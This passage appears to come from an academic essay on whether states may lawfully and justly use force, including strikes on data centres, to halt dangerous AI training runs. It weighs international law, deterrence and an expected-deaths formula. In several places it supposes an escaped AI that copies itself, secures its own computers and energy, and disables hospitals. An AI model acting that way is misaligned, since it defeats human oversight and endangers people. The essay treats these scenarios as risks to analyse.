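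Eckersley leaves climate change out of her emergency category because it is not immediate. Dalby (2007), in *Ecological Intervention and Anthropocene Ethics*, complains that this again singles out poor states as the ones in need of intervention. In his scenario, small island states send hundreds of islanders on a hired cruise ship to Vancouver, where they sit down on the main bridges and demand that Canada stop extracting oil from its tar sands. Their protest would do far less harm than the flooding they fear. Protesters could similarly block the road to a data centre without killing anyone or starting a war, though they would be unlikely to stop a run that the government wanted to finish.

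Milgrim (2026) argues in *Geoengineering as Defensive War* that climate change is an unjust war, or close enough to one, against the countries it may destroy. Those countries might defend themselves by putting sulphate particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. They would not need to attack any polluter's territory, but they would alter the weather everywhere, and countries harmed by the change might claim self-defence in turn. Milgrim concludes that just war theory needs revision because it was developed for identifiable parties in separate conflicts. Much the same difficulty would arise if two governments each saw the other's AI project as a threat to survival.

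A training run is like the failing reactor if that run alone is about to create an unstoppable system. Even then, the comparison is weak, because engineers understand how a reactor fails and can measure its temperature. If the danger comes from many models that gradually displace people, as in Critch and Tsimerman's starvation story, climate change is the better comparison, and bombing one site would achieve little.

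### The duty to prevent harm abroad

International law has rules for harm that nobody intended. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged land across the border in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The words "or permit" matter for AI because most frontier AI projects, like the smelter, belong to companies.

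The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), issued on 23 July, sets out the modern duty of states to prevent significant harm. The opinion concerned greenhouse gases, but several of its points would support concerns about AI. The duty can begin before any harm has occurred. Whether a risk is significant depends on the harm's likelihood and severity, so a modest chance of an enormous disaster may count. States may not ignore plausible signs of danger merely because the science is uncertain. The duty also covers harm with many contributors, even if each contribution would be insignificant alone.

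The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must make proper efforts but does not guarantee the result. It has to regulate private companies, enforce its rules, assess the risks of major projects, and in some cases notify and consult other states. The standard rises with the seriousness of the danger and with the state's resources. If a company causes damage because the state failed to regulate it, the state is responsible for that failure, whether or not the company acted on its behalf.

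A comparable duty for AI would require a host government to have dangerous models tested and to share the results with other governments. This would extend the environmental duty, since an uncontrolled AI system is not obviously an environmental hazard. The best support for the extension is an older and more general rule from the International Court of Justice's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, which held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

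The opinion also holds that a state can breach its duty without causing any damage, but that a state seeking compensation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. The judges rejected both the claim that climate change is too diffuse for anyone to prove this link and the claim that courts should presume it. A claimant must first connect an event or trend to climate change, often with scientific evidence, and then connect the damage to a particular state or group of states. Foster (2025) reads the opinion as outlining a way to prove causation.

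That pathway would be much harder to follow with AI. Scientists can estimate each country's total emissions, and the judges relied on detailed reports about what those emissions do. The amount of computation in a training run is not a comparable measure of its contribution to a later disaster. Compensation would be useless after extinction, so the helpful remedy is cessation, which requires the state to stop breaching its duty. The judges said that any state may demand this when another breaches its duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, even if the complaining state has suffered no damage. If courts extended this rule to AI, Kenya could demand that the United States regulate a dangerous run properly, though there might be no court to hear the claim.

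### Countermeasures and necessity

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) treat an omission as a possible breach, so a state can be responsible for failing to regulate. An injured state may then take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement with the wrongdoer. It must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, and its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. When a danger threatens all countries alike, it is unclear which of them count as injured, and lawyers disagree about whether others may take countermeasures on everyone's behalf.

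Countermeasures may not include force, and a state that regulates carelessly has not launched an armed attack that would justify self-defence. If any serious breach justified bombing, each government could decide for itself that a neighbour had supervised its companies badly and attack. The International Court of Justice rejected such self-help in the Corfu Channel case. Albania had failed to warn shipping about mines in its waters, and British sailors died when two warships struck them. The court held Albania responsible, but also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty when its navy later swept the mines without consent.

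By contrast, a state can plead necessity even if the other state has done nothing wrong. Article 25 of the Commission's articles requires that the act be the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril, and that it not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects or of the international community. The state also loses the plea if it contributed to the situation.

These conditions could excuse some limited measures against AI. Suppose a system escapes its developer and copies itself onto servers in a country whose government cannot respond in time. Another state might delete those copies remotely, which would intrude on the country's sovereignty but do it little harm. If the system was already disabling hospitals and nothing else could stop it in time, the plea would be fairly strong. The intervening state might still owe compensation for any damage.

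Destroying a working frontier data centre would be harder to justify on grounds of necessity. The host state could say that its economy and security depended on the site. The attacker would also have to show that its strike did not fall under the rule that necessity cannot excuse aggression. Some lawyers argue that this rule does not cover small uses of force, but a strike on one of the largest data centres in the world would be hard to describe as small.

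The condition that a state must not have contributed to the danger would exclude many of the states most capable of acting. A government that has encouraged its own companies to race ahead has helped create the danger it cites, especially if its rival sped up in response. A country with no frontier developers would have a stronger plea, but few such countries could forcibly shut down a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia.

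## Who could authorise a halt

A state that pleads necessity or self-defence decides for itself that the danger is grave enough, and others can object only afterwards. Just war theorists have usually also required right authority, which means that the decision to use force must come from a body entitled to make it. The obvious body is the UN Security Council, but a coalition might claim the authority when the Council is deadlocked, and a state might grant it in advance by signing a treaty.

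### The Security Council and the veto

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". It may then impose sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42. A threat to the peace need not involve an attack or any of R2P's four crimes. The Charter does not define the phrase, and the Council has interpreted it broadly. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it called the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons such a threat and ordered every state to pass laws keeping these weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. In 2014 it applied the phrase to an unintended danger, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

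The Council could therefore find that a reckless training run threatened the peace, order the host government to stop it and, if it refused, authorise other states to disable the site. Buchanan and Keohane (2004) note in *The Preventive Use of Force* that most authorities think the Council may approve even preventive force, but that a state may not use it without the Council's approval. They add in a later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, that the Council's legal powers are practically unlimited when the great powers agree, and that no court reviews its decisions.

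Still, the Council can call something a threat without approving force against it. Its Ebola resolution asked states for medical help and open borders. In conflicts between states, it has authorised force only twice, for Korea in 1950 and against Iraq in 1990, and both times one country had already invaded another. A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540, obliging every state to license large training runs, would be a much more likely first step.

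A Security Council decision to authorise a halt by force needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Article 27 requires parties to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is considering peaceful settlement, so a government could still veto an attack on itself. The United States would veto any resolution against the training sites in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas, and China would veto any against the site in Horinger. The Council therefore cannot authorise a halt in the two countries where most frontier training happens.

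That leaves a host exposed if it has neither a veto nor an ally that would use one. A Gulf state whose data centres served American companies could probably count on Washington. A large non-aligned country such as India or Brazil would have less certain protection. A government that both Washington and Beijing distrusted would be the most exposed, but even it could later gain a protector. The Council repeatedly imposed sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, but Russia and China vetoed new ones in 2022. A government bombed with the Council's approval could fairly complain that the American veto would protect an identical run in Texas.

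The political scientist Inis Claude, quoted in Buchanan and Keohane's 2004 article, defended the veto by comparing it to "a fuse in an electrical circuit". When the great powers are in sharp conflict, the Council ought to be unable to act, because enforcing its decision could mean a war between them. This defence is especially good here, since a valid resolution to bomb a training site in Tennessee would be more dangerous than no resolution.

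The General Assembly offers no real way round a Security Council veto. Under its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, it may recommend collective measures when a veto blocks the Council, but armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A training run would at most be a threat to the peace, and the Assembly's recommendations are not binding.

### Kosovo and coalitions without a mandate

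NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks in 1999 to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking Kosovo's Albanians. It had no mandate from the Council, where Russia was committed to vetoing any enforcement action. An independent commission co-chaired by the South African judge Richard Goldstone later called the campaign illegal, because the Council had not approved it, but legitimate. According to RFE/RL, the commissioners considered it legitimate because diplomatic options had run out and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression under Serbian rule.

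A coalition planning to strike a data centre could also exhaust diplomacy, for example by asking for inspections and offering to pause its own training runs. But it could not point to anyone it had freed. In Kosovo, the oppression was documented before the bombing started, and refugees went home when it ended. After a strike on a training run, life in the rest of the world would go on as before, but it would also have done so without the strike if the model had been harmless. The verdict on Kosovo could apply to such a strike only if other evidence replaced visible suffering, such as an earlier model from the same developer that had escaped and killed people.

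The commissioners also criticised the diplomacy before the war. In the summary that Balkan Witness reproduces, they observe that in the end only the use of force can keep a threat of force credible. States that relied on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would face the same pressure. Once they had publicly threatened to sabotage a project, they would have a reason to attack it regardless of how dangerous it was.

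Buchanan and Keohane offer a more general defence of acting without the Council. They think the Council is legitimate but not the only legitimate authority, because it has repeatedly failed to stop atrocities, as in Rwanda, and is unlikely to be reformed. They conclude that states may try to build a better alternative if it has a reasonable chance of working and an acceptably low risk of doing harm. This argument depends on the Council's record, and the Council has no comparable record on AI, because no government has asked it to stop a training run that then led to disaster. The Council would predictably be unable to act against the United States or China, but any alternative body would also have to deal with those two countries.

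One alternative is a coalition of democracies. Brookings' *Preventive War a Useful Tool* suggests that elected governments deciding together would have more legitimacy than any one of them, and that a state unable to persuade its fellow democracies should hesitate, as the United States should have done over Iraq. This is a sensible check on a single government, but in their later paper Buchanan and Keohane doubt that such a coalition is worth the risk. Russia and China would probably see it as an alliance against them, and a leading proposal of this kind would oblige members not to use force against one another. Under that rule, the coalition could attack data centres in China but not the largest ones in the world, which are in member states.

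### Force on behalf of international peace

The philosopher Cécile Fabre asks when a threat to international peace justifies outsiders in using force in a war between other states. She argues that a rule matters because of the interests it protects, so an outsider has to show what wrongful harm it or others would suffer. She therefore rejects the common argument that killing people is justified because an aggressor wrongs every state by breaking a rule they all share. She also denies that every war endangers the world. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, nobody suggested that it would go on to attack Britain's allies.

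The same reasoning weakens the case for using force against a state solely because it breached a moratorium. Exceeding the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty harms nobody by itself, so a coalition would have to show that the particular run was dangerous.

Unlike many writers on war, Fabre assumes that states may sometimes use force against wrongful harm that has not yet happened. But in her cases the aggressor has already unjustly invaded or raided its neighbour, and the outsider fights partly to deter it, or other states, from doing worse. Outsiders have much less to respond to when a developer has attacked nobody.

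Fabre's discussion of deterrence also limits how much force a coalition could use. Suppose a cyber operation would stop a run, but the coalition prefers to bomb the site to frighten developers elsewhere. The extra deaths and damage would serve to deter others, and Fabre thinks a state may not inflict them unless the target shares responsibility for what those others do. It might share some if it had foreseen that its success would embolden them. A developer that starts a race can usually foresee that rivals will follow, so the exception may apply here. But businesses routinely encourage imitators, and the developer would be responsible for a wrong only if the imitators' runs were also wrongful.

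Fabre ends with a difficulty that fits AI closely. Deterrent force works least well against strong states, which are the most able to endanger the world. Against a nuclear power, it may cause the catastrophe it was meant to avert. She concludes that not intervening by force may be the right response to the most serious military threats. When governments are unsure and the stakes are roughly equal, she thinks they should risk allowing harm rather than risk causing it. Someone who fears extinction will reply that the stakes are not equal, since a mistaken strike kills some people while mistaken restraint might kill everyone. That is a fair reply about a strike on a small state, but a strike between nuclear powers might also kill an enormous number of people.

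### Consent given in advance

African governments have gone furthest in agreeing beforehand to intervention in their own countries. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, which they adopted in 2000, recognises "the right of the Union to intervene in a Member State" in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly, made up of the members' heads of state and government, decides whether to intervene.

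Lawyers disagree about what Article 4(h) permits. Article 53 of the Charter requires regional organisations to obtain Security Council authorisation before enforcement, but Article 4(h) does not mention it, as Amvane (2015) observes in *Intervention pursuant to article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act*. In *Reflections on the African Union's Right to Intervene*, Dyani-Mhango holds that international law allows the Union to intervene and that the Union's own law obliges it to. In *Intervention in Response to Atrocities*, published by Afronomicslaw, Tladi (2022) favours a restrictive reading because the ban on force is a peremptory norm, a rule that states may not contract out of.

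The Union had still not used Article 4(h) when Tladi wrote. It came close in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and proposed invoking the article if the government refused entry. The government refused, and the following month the Assembly declined to send troops without Burundi's consent. Members have also been slow to ratify a 2003 amendment that would add serious threats to "legitimate order" to the grounds for intervention. By 2014 it had 28 of the 36 ratifications it needed, according to Völkerrechtsblog.

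The Protective Actions in Scher and colleagues' draft require states to consent to much more than the African Union's rule does. African Union members agree that their peers may act together, after a collective decision, against crimes that almost everyone condemns. Parties to the draft would agree, under Article XII, that any single party may attack on its own judgement, possibly over a computation that was lawful the year before. The African Union also claims its right to intervene only over its members, while the draft's parties would claim theirs over non-parties too.

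A treaty cannot give its parties the right to forcibly stop a training run in a state that has not joined it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties states the general rule that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If the United States and China agree that either may bomb an undeclared data centre in Brazil, they have settled what each will tolerate from the other, but Brazil keeps its existing right not to be attacked.

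Among the parties, the legal position is less clear. A government's invitation would make foreign help lawful, but a strike under Article XII would usually fall on a government that objected at the time. One view is that its earlier signature still counts as consent. The opposing view is that a state which resists has withdrawn its consent. On this view, a treaty that still allows force against it conflicts with a peremptory norm and is therefore void, not just secondary to the Charter. The second view seems better, since otherwise powerful states could collect permanent permissions to invade weaker ones. Turkey relied on such a permission when it invaded Cyprus after a coup there in 1974. In a 1960 treaty, Cyprus had let its guarantors, including Turkey, take action to restore its constitutional order. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops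 are still on the island.

Buchanan and Keohane try to avoid this difficulty in their later paper by proposing that a fragile democracy sign a contract allowing chosen states to intervene if someone violently overthrows its government. Some lawyers would object that no state can consent to force against itself. Buchanan and Keohane answer that the contract is with the people, and that force would be directed only at those who had taken power from them. A legitimate government could revoke the contract at will, and nine members of the Security Council could cancel it without facing a veto.

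The answer does not transfer to AI. The government under attack would often be the one that signed the treaty, still in office and perhaps popular because of its AI industry. If it could revoke its consent at will, it would do so just before starting the run. The draft treaty prevents this by requiring twelve months' notice, but that means relying on consent the state no longer gives. Governments might also sign under pressure. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was obtained by an unlawful threat of force, so a country that joined only to keep its data centres from becoming targets could later claim it was never bound.

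### Accountability before and after a strike

In their 2004 article, Buchanan and Keohane assumed that preventive force would sometimes be justified, and asked what institutions could keep governments honest about using it. Under their scheme, a state that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of other states. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees to let an impartial body review afterwards whether its statements were accurate and its use of force was proportionate. States that opposed the action face the same review. If a veto blocks the proposal, its supporters may take it to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. Buchanan and Keohane doubt this last part of the scheme in their later paper.

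Penalties can fall on the state that attacked or on those that stood aside. A state that attacked without good reason pays compensation. It could deposit the money beforehand so that it can't simply refuse to pay, as Iran and the United States deposited assets when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. If it has occupied the country, it loses much of its say over what happens there. According to *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018), a state that turns out to have been right has performed a public service, and those that stood aside may have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace.

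An intervening permanent member could veto a report against itself, so Buchanan and Keohane borrow Thomas Franck's suggestion that the Council agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural. Nine votes would then suffice, and no member would have a veto. All five permanent members would have to accept this arrangement, because under their 1945 statement they may also veto the decision to call a question procedural.

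Buchanan and Keohane were writing about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, but their procedure can be applied to a training run. The accusing state would have to show where the run was, how large it was, and why the finished model was likely to escape control. The last point would probably depend on leaks from inside the project, backed by proof that the developer had refused inspection. The state would also have to explain why a later, less violent step would not work.

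Showing all this to the full Council might expose a source inside the company, spread dangerous technical knowledge, and prompt the developer to copy its latest checkpoint to another country. A closed hearing before a technical panel would reduce these risks. Fabre proposes a separate body to assess calls for force, with UN agencies and human rights groups sitting alongside states. An AI version could add independent model testers. The developer should be able to respond, since it may have test results that its accusers lack. There would be time for a hearing during a frontier run, but probably not during a much smaller one at the draft treaty's limit.

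The later review would be harder, because reviewers could not test the model that the strike had prevented. They could check the size of the run, read the developer's messages and test any surviving checkpoint, so they could catch a government that had invented evidence. But they would still have to judge whether the accuser's forecast had been reasonable, and states that disagreed before the strike would probably still disagree.

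A state that launches a mistaken strike should at least pay for what it destroyed. The chips at one frontier site can cost billions of dollars, and the state would also owe compensation for the dead, the injured and users who lost service, so the deposit would have to be very large. Money might not deter a government that wanted to cripple a competitor. A better penalty would be to make it hand over as much computing capacity as it destroyed, or suspend its own comparable runs until the victim had rebuilt, so that it could not gain a lead from a mistaken strike.

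The penalty for wrongly blocking a strike can be imposed only if people survive the result. States that opposed action might be penalised after a smaller disaster, but not after extinction, the danger that most worries supporters of a halt. For that danger, the scheme would in practice punish only those who acted, and it would have to rely on states' fear for their own survival to deter them from wrongly blocking a strike.

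Banta reports several objections to the scheme. Some critics think that only a world government could bind powerful states to the review. Buchanan replies that such states have reasons to submit because they need credibility and allies. Michael Doyle, who made a similar proposal, would judge how likely a threat is partly from a state's announced threats, past aggression and type of regime. These factors help in assessing a dictator with missiles but are almost no help in predicting whether a model will escape its makers' control. Luban sympathises with the aim of building such institutions but points out that they do not exist. That is still true, and the governments that would have to create them have the most AI projects to protect.

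### How Article XII compares

Scher and colleagues' draft also requires a public statement and a later review, but the acting state need not convince anyone beforehand. Article XII permits one state acting alone to use preventive force, though Lango questions whether such force can ever satisfy just war principles. The article provides for no deposit or compensation, and no penalty for states that wrongly opposed a strike.

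The United States and China could each block a finding by the Executive Council, so its review would effectively constrain only other parties, such as Japan or France. A country that the United States had bombed by mistake would have to seek redress from a body on which the United States had a veto. The Security Council has the same fault, and Buchanan and Keohane wanted to keep it out of their own review.

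The imbalance is clearest in the rules on inspection. Scher and colleagues let a party request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which the host must open within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus, and the host must accept the inspectors. A Protective Action needs no such approval. If China suspected a secret run in Texas, the United States could lawfully refuse the inspection, while China, with credible evidence, could claim a right to attack the site. It would be safer if any party could demand an inspection on modest evidence and no party could strike without the agreement of states that had no competing project.

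## Last resort, chances of success and proportionality

Even a government with a just cause and the agreement of neutral states may be wrong to attack. The commission that proposed R2P in 2001 set further tests, called precautionary principles. A government need not have tried every peaceful measure, but it must have reasonable grounds for thinking that the ones it skipped would have failed. The operation must be no larger or longer than its purpose requires. It must also have a reasonable chance of averting the harm without making things worse than inaction would. The commission also required right intention, a test that a government would fail if it mainly wanted to cripple a competitor.

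If a foreign training run really might kill everyone and the host government has licensed it, these tests determine whether other states may stop it by force.

### What would have to fail first

In their notes on Article XII, Scher and colleagues say that airstrikes should come only after all diplomacy has failed. The notes are stricter than the article itself, which lets a party skip the peaceful steps when time is short.

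The first step is to show the host government the evidence and ask it to stop. A state with its own frontier projects could offer to pause them in return. It could also share what it knows about making such systems safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that no state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away solutions. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government that knew how to make a foreign run safer but withheld that knowledge could hardly claim to have exhausted peaceful means.

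Inspection would come next. A host that turns away a rival's experts may only be protecting its secrets. Its refusal is much more suspicious if it also turns away testers from a neutral country who have promised to report only whether the model is dangerous.

Chip controls work more slowly than an attack, but they don't involve force. The United States has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently tried to race. It also weakens any American claim that force is a last resort, because a government that lets a developer buy chips has not exhausted the peaceful means of stopping it. China has no comparable control over the chips that American developers use, so a peaceful measure available to one state may not be available to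 another.

Sanctions on the developer, its suppliers or its country's whole economy usually take longer to work than a training run takes to finish. A government surprised by a secret run could reasonably skip them, but a government that had watched a competitor's runs grow for years without objecting would be partly responsible for the emergency.

The United States and China held talks on AI in 2026. While such talks continue, neither government can say that diplomacy has failed or that the other refuses to discuss the subject. But neither has to wait indefinitely, because a host could drag out negotiations until its model was finished. Either government can test whether the other is stalling by asking it to pause training during the talks. Refusing to pause even for a few weeks would be better evidence that diplomacy had failed than slow negotiations would be. Talks between two governments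 also do little for the rest of the world, and a third country that fears both their projects would have to seek talks of its own.

A state that fears domination more than extinction has another peaceful option, which is to ask for reassurance. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. It could make public promises that it would suffer for breaking, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its models should behave. It could also take steps that would make abusing its position very difficult or impossible.

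Patell and Guest doubt that any of these measures would fully reassure a government already convinced that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and would use it. But most rivals will be less certain, and some may expect an American lead to be temporary, so partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. These measures would not reassure anyone who fears an accident, because a developer can sincerely promise not to abuse a system and still lose control of it.

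### Whether a halt would end the danger

A strike that destroys every chip in a building still fails if the catastrophe happens somewhere else two years later. It would end the danger only if it left the developer with no usable checkpoint and no wish to try again, and if nobody else were developing a similar system. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these could pay for a frontier run today, but costs fall, and an attack on the leading developer would not make the others more careful.

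Delay is a more realistic aim. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the owner can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training to another. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. After a smaller attack, the host government could take over the surviving chips and give them all to its best developer, which might then have more computing power than before.

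The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Delaney suggests multiplying the chance that researchers would learn to control superintelligence in the extra time by the value of the future that would follow, and comparing the result with the harm of a possible nuclear war. A year would be valuable if both countries spent it on safety research under an agreed pause, but much less so if the target country spent it moving its projects underground and putting them under army control.

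Delaney thinks that sabotage might lead to an agreed pause, because if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and they cover cyberattacks and covert damage as well as missiles. A six-month delay is also short if the aim is to prevent extinction.

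A threat might work without an attack, as proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) hope, but only under demanding conditions. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists several: the threatening state must be able to communicate a clear red line, others must believe it can and will act, and the threatened state must respond to incentives. Wildeford and Delaney doubt there is a clear line. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a developer can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MAIM's defenders would draw the line at fully automated AI research, but that line may already be blurring. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this process are arguably visible, since AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering.

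Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, at different times in different fields, rather than at a single threshold. If he is right, no single run is decisive, and a government that destroyed one would have started a war over a small part of the problem.

Strikes on large sites may also become less useful over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, predicts that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and training spread across many places will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for frontier work. Attacks would give developers a reason to make that shift sooner. Some analysts want governments to encourage it. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden AI infrastructure so that nobody could gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting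 Stability*, similarly recommend making this infrastructure more resilient instead of restricting the pace of AI. Both plans would make war less tempting but also make it harder to halt a run that really was dangerous.

Delaney describes the opposite policy for people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race. They would want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would accept weaker computer security so that rivals could see what was being developed. Weakening security seems unwise, since it would also help criminals and terrorists steal the models.

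If the system has already escaped, bombing may be useless. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on future defence, warns that even physical force may have little effect on an uncontrolled AI that can copy itself and secure its own computers and energy. It therefore recommends preparing specialist teams and resources in advance. Rendall and colleagues think such a system could spread over the internet as viruses do, or offer its services to a government that had little to lose. They conclude that people could stop it only before it became superintelligent. A strike is therefore most likely to succeed early, but that is also when a government has the least evidence for it.

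### The chance of war

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether the approach of AGI might tempt states into preventive war. They assumed that rapid progress would continue and used three scenarios to examine its political effects. They concluded that the absolute probability of war was low, and that a state was relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

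The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same two findings. Its framework, which the newsletter Import AI quotes, has four variables: how the balance of power is expected to shift, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.

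The finding about monopoly weakens the hope that strikes would keep the world safe. If a state that already has AGI bombs a second project, it removes a competitor but leaves its own system running. It could easily describe the attack as a safety measure.

The RAND result also doesn't show that a strike would be safe, because Burdette and Demelash estimated how likely states are to start a preventive war, not how likely a strike is to escalate once it has happened. Preventive war may be unlikely precisely because leaders expect that a strike would probably escalate.

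Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a preventive war is likely. They think that politicians will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a foreign programme, and that nuclear powers will hesitate to fight over an activity that looks harmless. They make an exception for a rival about to gain a decisive advantage. A government might then accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed.

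Patell and Guest place the RAND researchers at one extreme and Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed MAIM and think preventive conflict is much more likely, at the other. Both sides could be right about different years. Leaders who think AI is an ordinary industry have no reason to attack it, but warnings about its power might change their minds.

A cyber operation could also cross the threshold of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers learned to resist hacking and better surveillance made covert sabotage impossible, a government could maintain its deterrent only by threatening missile strikes. The paper calls that situation dangerously unstable, although it generally considers deterrence promising because deterrence would slow both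 sides down.

*The Responsibility to Protect* concludes that its tests would probably rule out attacking a permanent member of the Security Council, partly because of the danger of escalation. It says it is hard to imagine such an attack achieving its aim or avoiding a major conflict, and that the same is true of other major powers. It accepts the charge of double standards, arguing that the inability to rescue everyone does not justify never intervening.

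On its face, this excludes strikes on both countries where most frontier training takes place. But the commissioners were comparing a great war with a massacre in one country, and a great war could be the lesser evil if the alternative was the death of everyone. Their other doubt, about whether intervention would succeed, is harder to answer, because the size of the danger does not justify an attack that would not achieve its aim.

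### Counting expected deaths

A simple formula brings these questions together. Let p be the chance that the run causes a catastrophe if nobody interferes, r the share of that risk that a strike removes, and N the number of people the catastrophe would kill. Let q be the chance that the strike starts a major war, and M the number of people that war would kill. If only expected deaths matter, meaning the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability, a strike is proportionate when

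p × r × N > q × M

The following figures are invented to show how the formula works. Let N be 8 billion, r 10%, q 5% and M 500 million. Expected deaths from the war are then 5% of 500 million, or 25 million. The strike prevents p × 800 million expected deaths. The two are equal when p is 25 ÷ 800, or about 3.1%.

| Invented case | Expected deaths prevented | Expected deaths from war | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
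| p = 1% | 8 million | 25 million | Disproportionate |
| p = 10% | 80 million | 25 million | Proportionate |
| p = 10%, but r = 1% | 8 million | 25 million | Disproportionate |
| p = 10%, but q = 50% | 80 million | 250 million | Disproportionate |
| p = 10%, but M = 5 billion | 80 million | 250 million | Disproportionate |

Informed people's estimates for AI as a whole differ by more than the gap between 1% and 10%, and nobody has a reliable estimate for a single run. A government could therefore reach either verdict without saying anything obviously false. A tenfold error in r, q or M matters just as much. Each of the last three cases raises the threshold for p from about 3.1% to about 31%.

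The value of r deserves the most attention because it is easy to overestimate. Destroying a run may not remove all its risk. In the earlier example of two independent runs that each have a 10% chance of killing everyone, permanently ending one would give an r of 90%, since there is a 10% chance that the other would have killed everyone anyway. If the developer resumes from a checkpoint within a few months, r is close to zero. It could even be negative if the attack drives the project into hiding and makes its engineers hurry. In that case, no value of p would justify the strike.

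The formula also permits strikes most readily against weak countries. Suppose the target has no nuclear weapons and no powerful allies, so that q is only 0.1%. With the other figures unchanged, a strike would be proportionate if the run had about a one in 1,600 chance of causing a catastrophe. A run in the United States or China could be fifty times as likely to cause one, and a strike on it would still be disproportionate.

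A rival can do the same calculation. If Washington and Beijing each believe the other's run has a 10% chance of killing everyone, each arrives at 80 million against 25 million and concludes it may attack. This creates the pressure to strike first that Schelling described, and that pressure raises q. However, when Root extends the model of mutual sabotage to cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment, conditions for cooperation can appear.

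Other governments can make the same calculation, and only one has to overestimate the danger for an attack to follow. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse": when any one of several parties can act alone, the least cautious decides for all of them. They apply it to developers, but it applies equally to governments considering an attack. If ten governments could strike and nine judged a run to be safe, the tenth could still start a war.

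The formula is an incomplete test because it compares a strike only with doing nothing. If an inspection would remove the same 10% of the risk without any danger of war, the strike is unjustified at every value of p. A joint pause would be better still, since it would reduce the risk from both countries' runs.

The calculation also treats all deaths alike. A strike that killed 200 technicians and guards would kill far fewer people than the 80 million it would save on average, but those 200 deaths would be certain, while the strike would usually save nobody. Most of the 200 would not be liable to attack either. Many philosophers think it is worse to kill people than to fail to save them. A government that counted each death in a war it started as ten times as bad as a death it failed to prevent would need p to be above 31% again. That weighting is debatable because the retaliating state would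 cause some of the deaths in such a war, but a government that foresaw the retaliation can't ignore them.

Counting future generations instead lowers the threshold. If N included a thousand future people for each person now alive, the threshold for bombing would fall to about 0.003%, and almost any large run might meet it. But a nuclear war could also prevent many future lives, so anyone who counts future people has to consider them on both sides of the comparison.

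The formula omits any good the model might have done, such as finding new medicines, and it covers only one strike. A policy of attacking every dangerous run would repeat the risk. If each strike had an independent 5% chance of starting a major war, ten strikes would have about a 40% chance of starting at least one.

### The attacks on data centres in 2026

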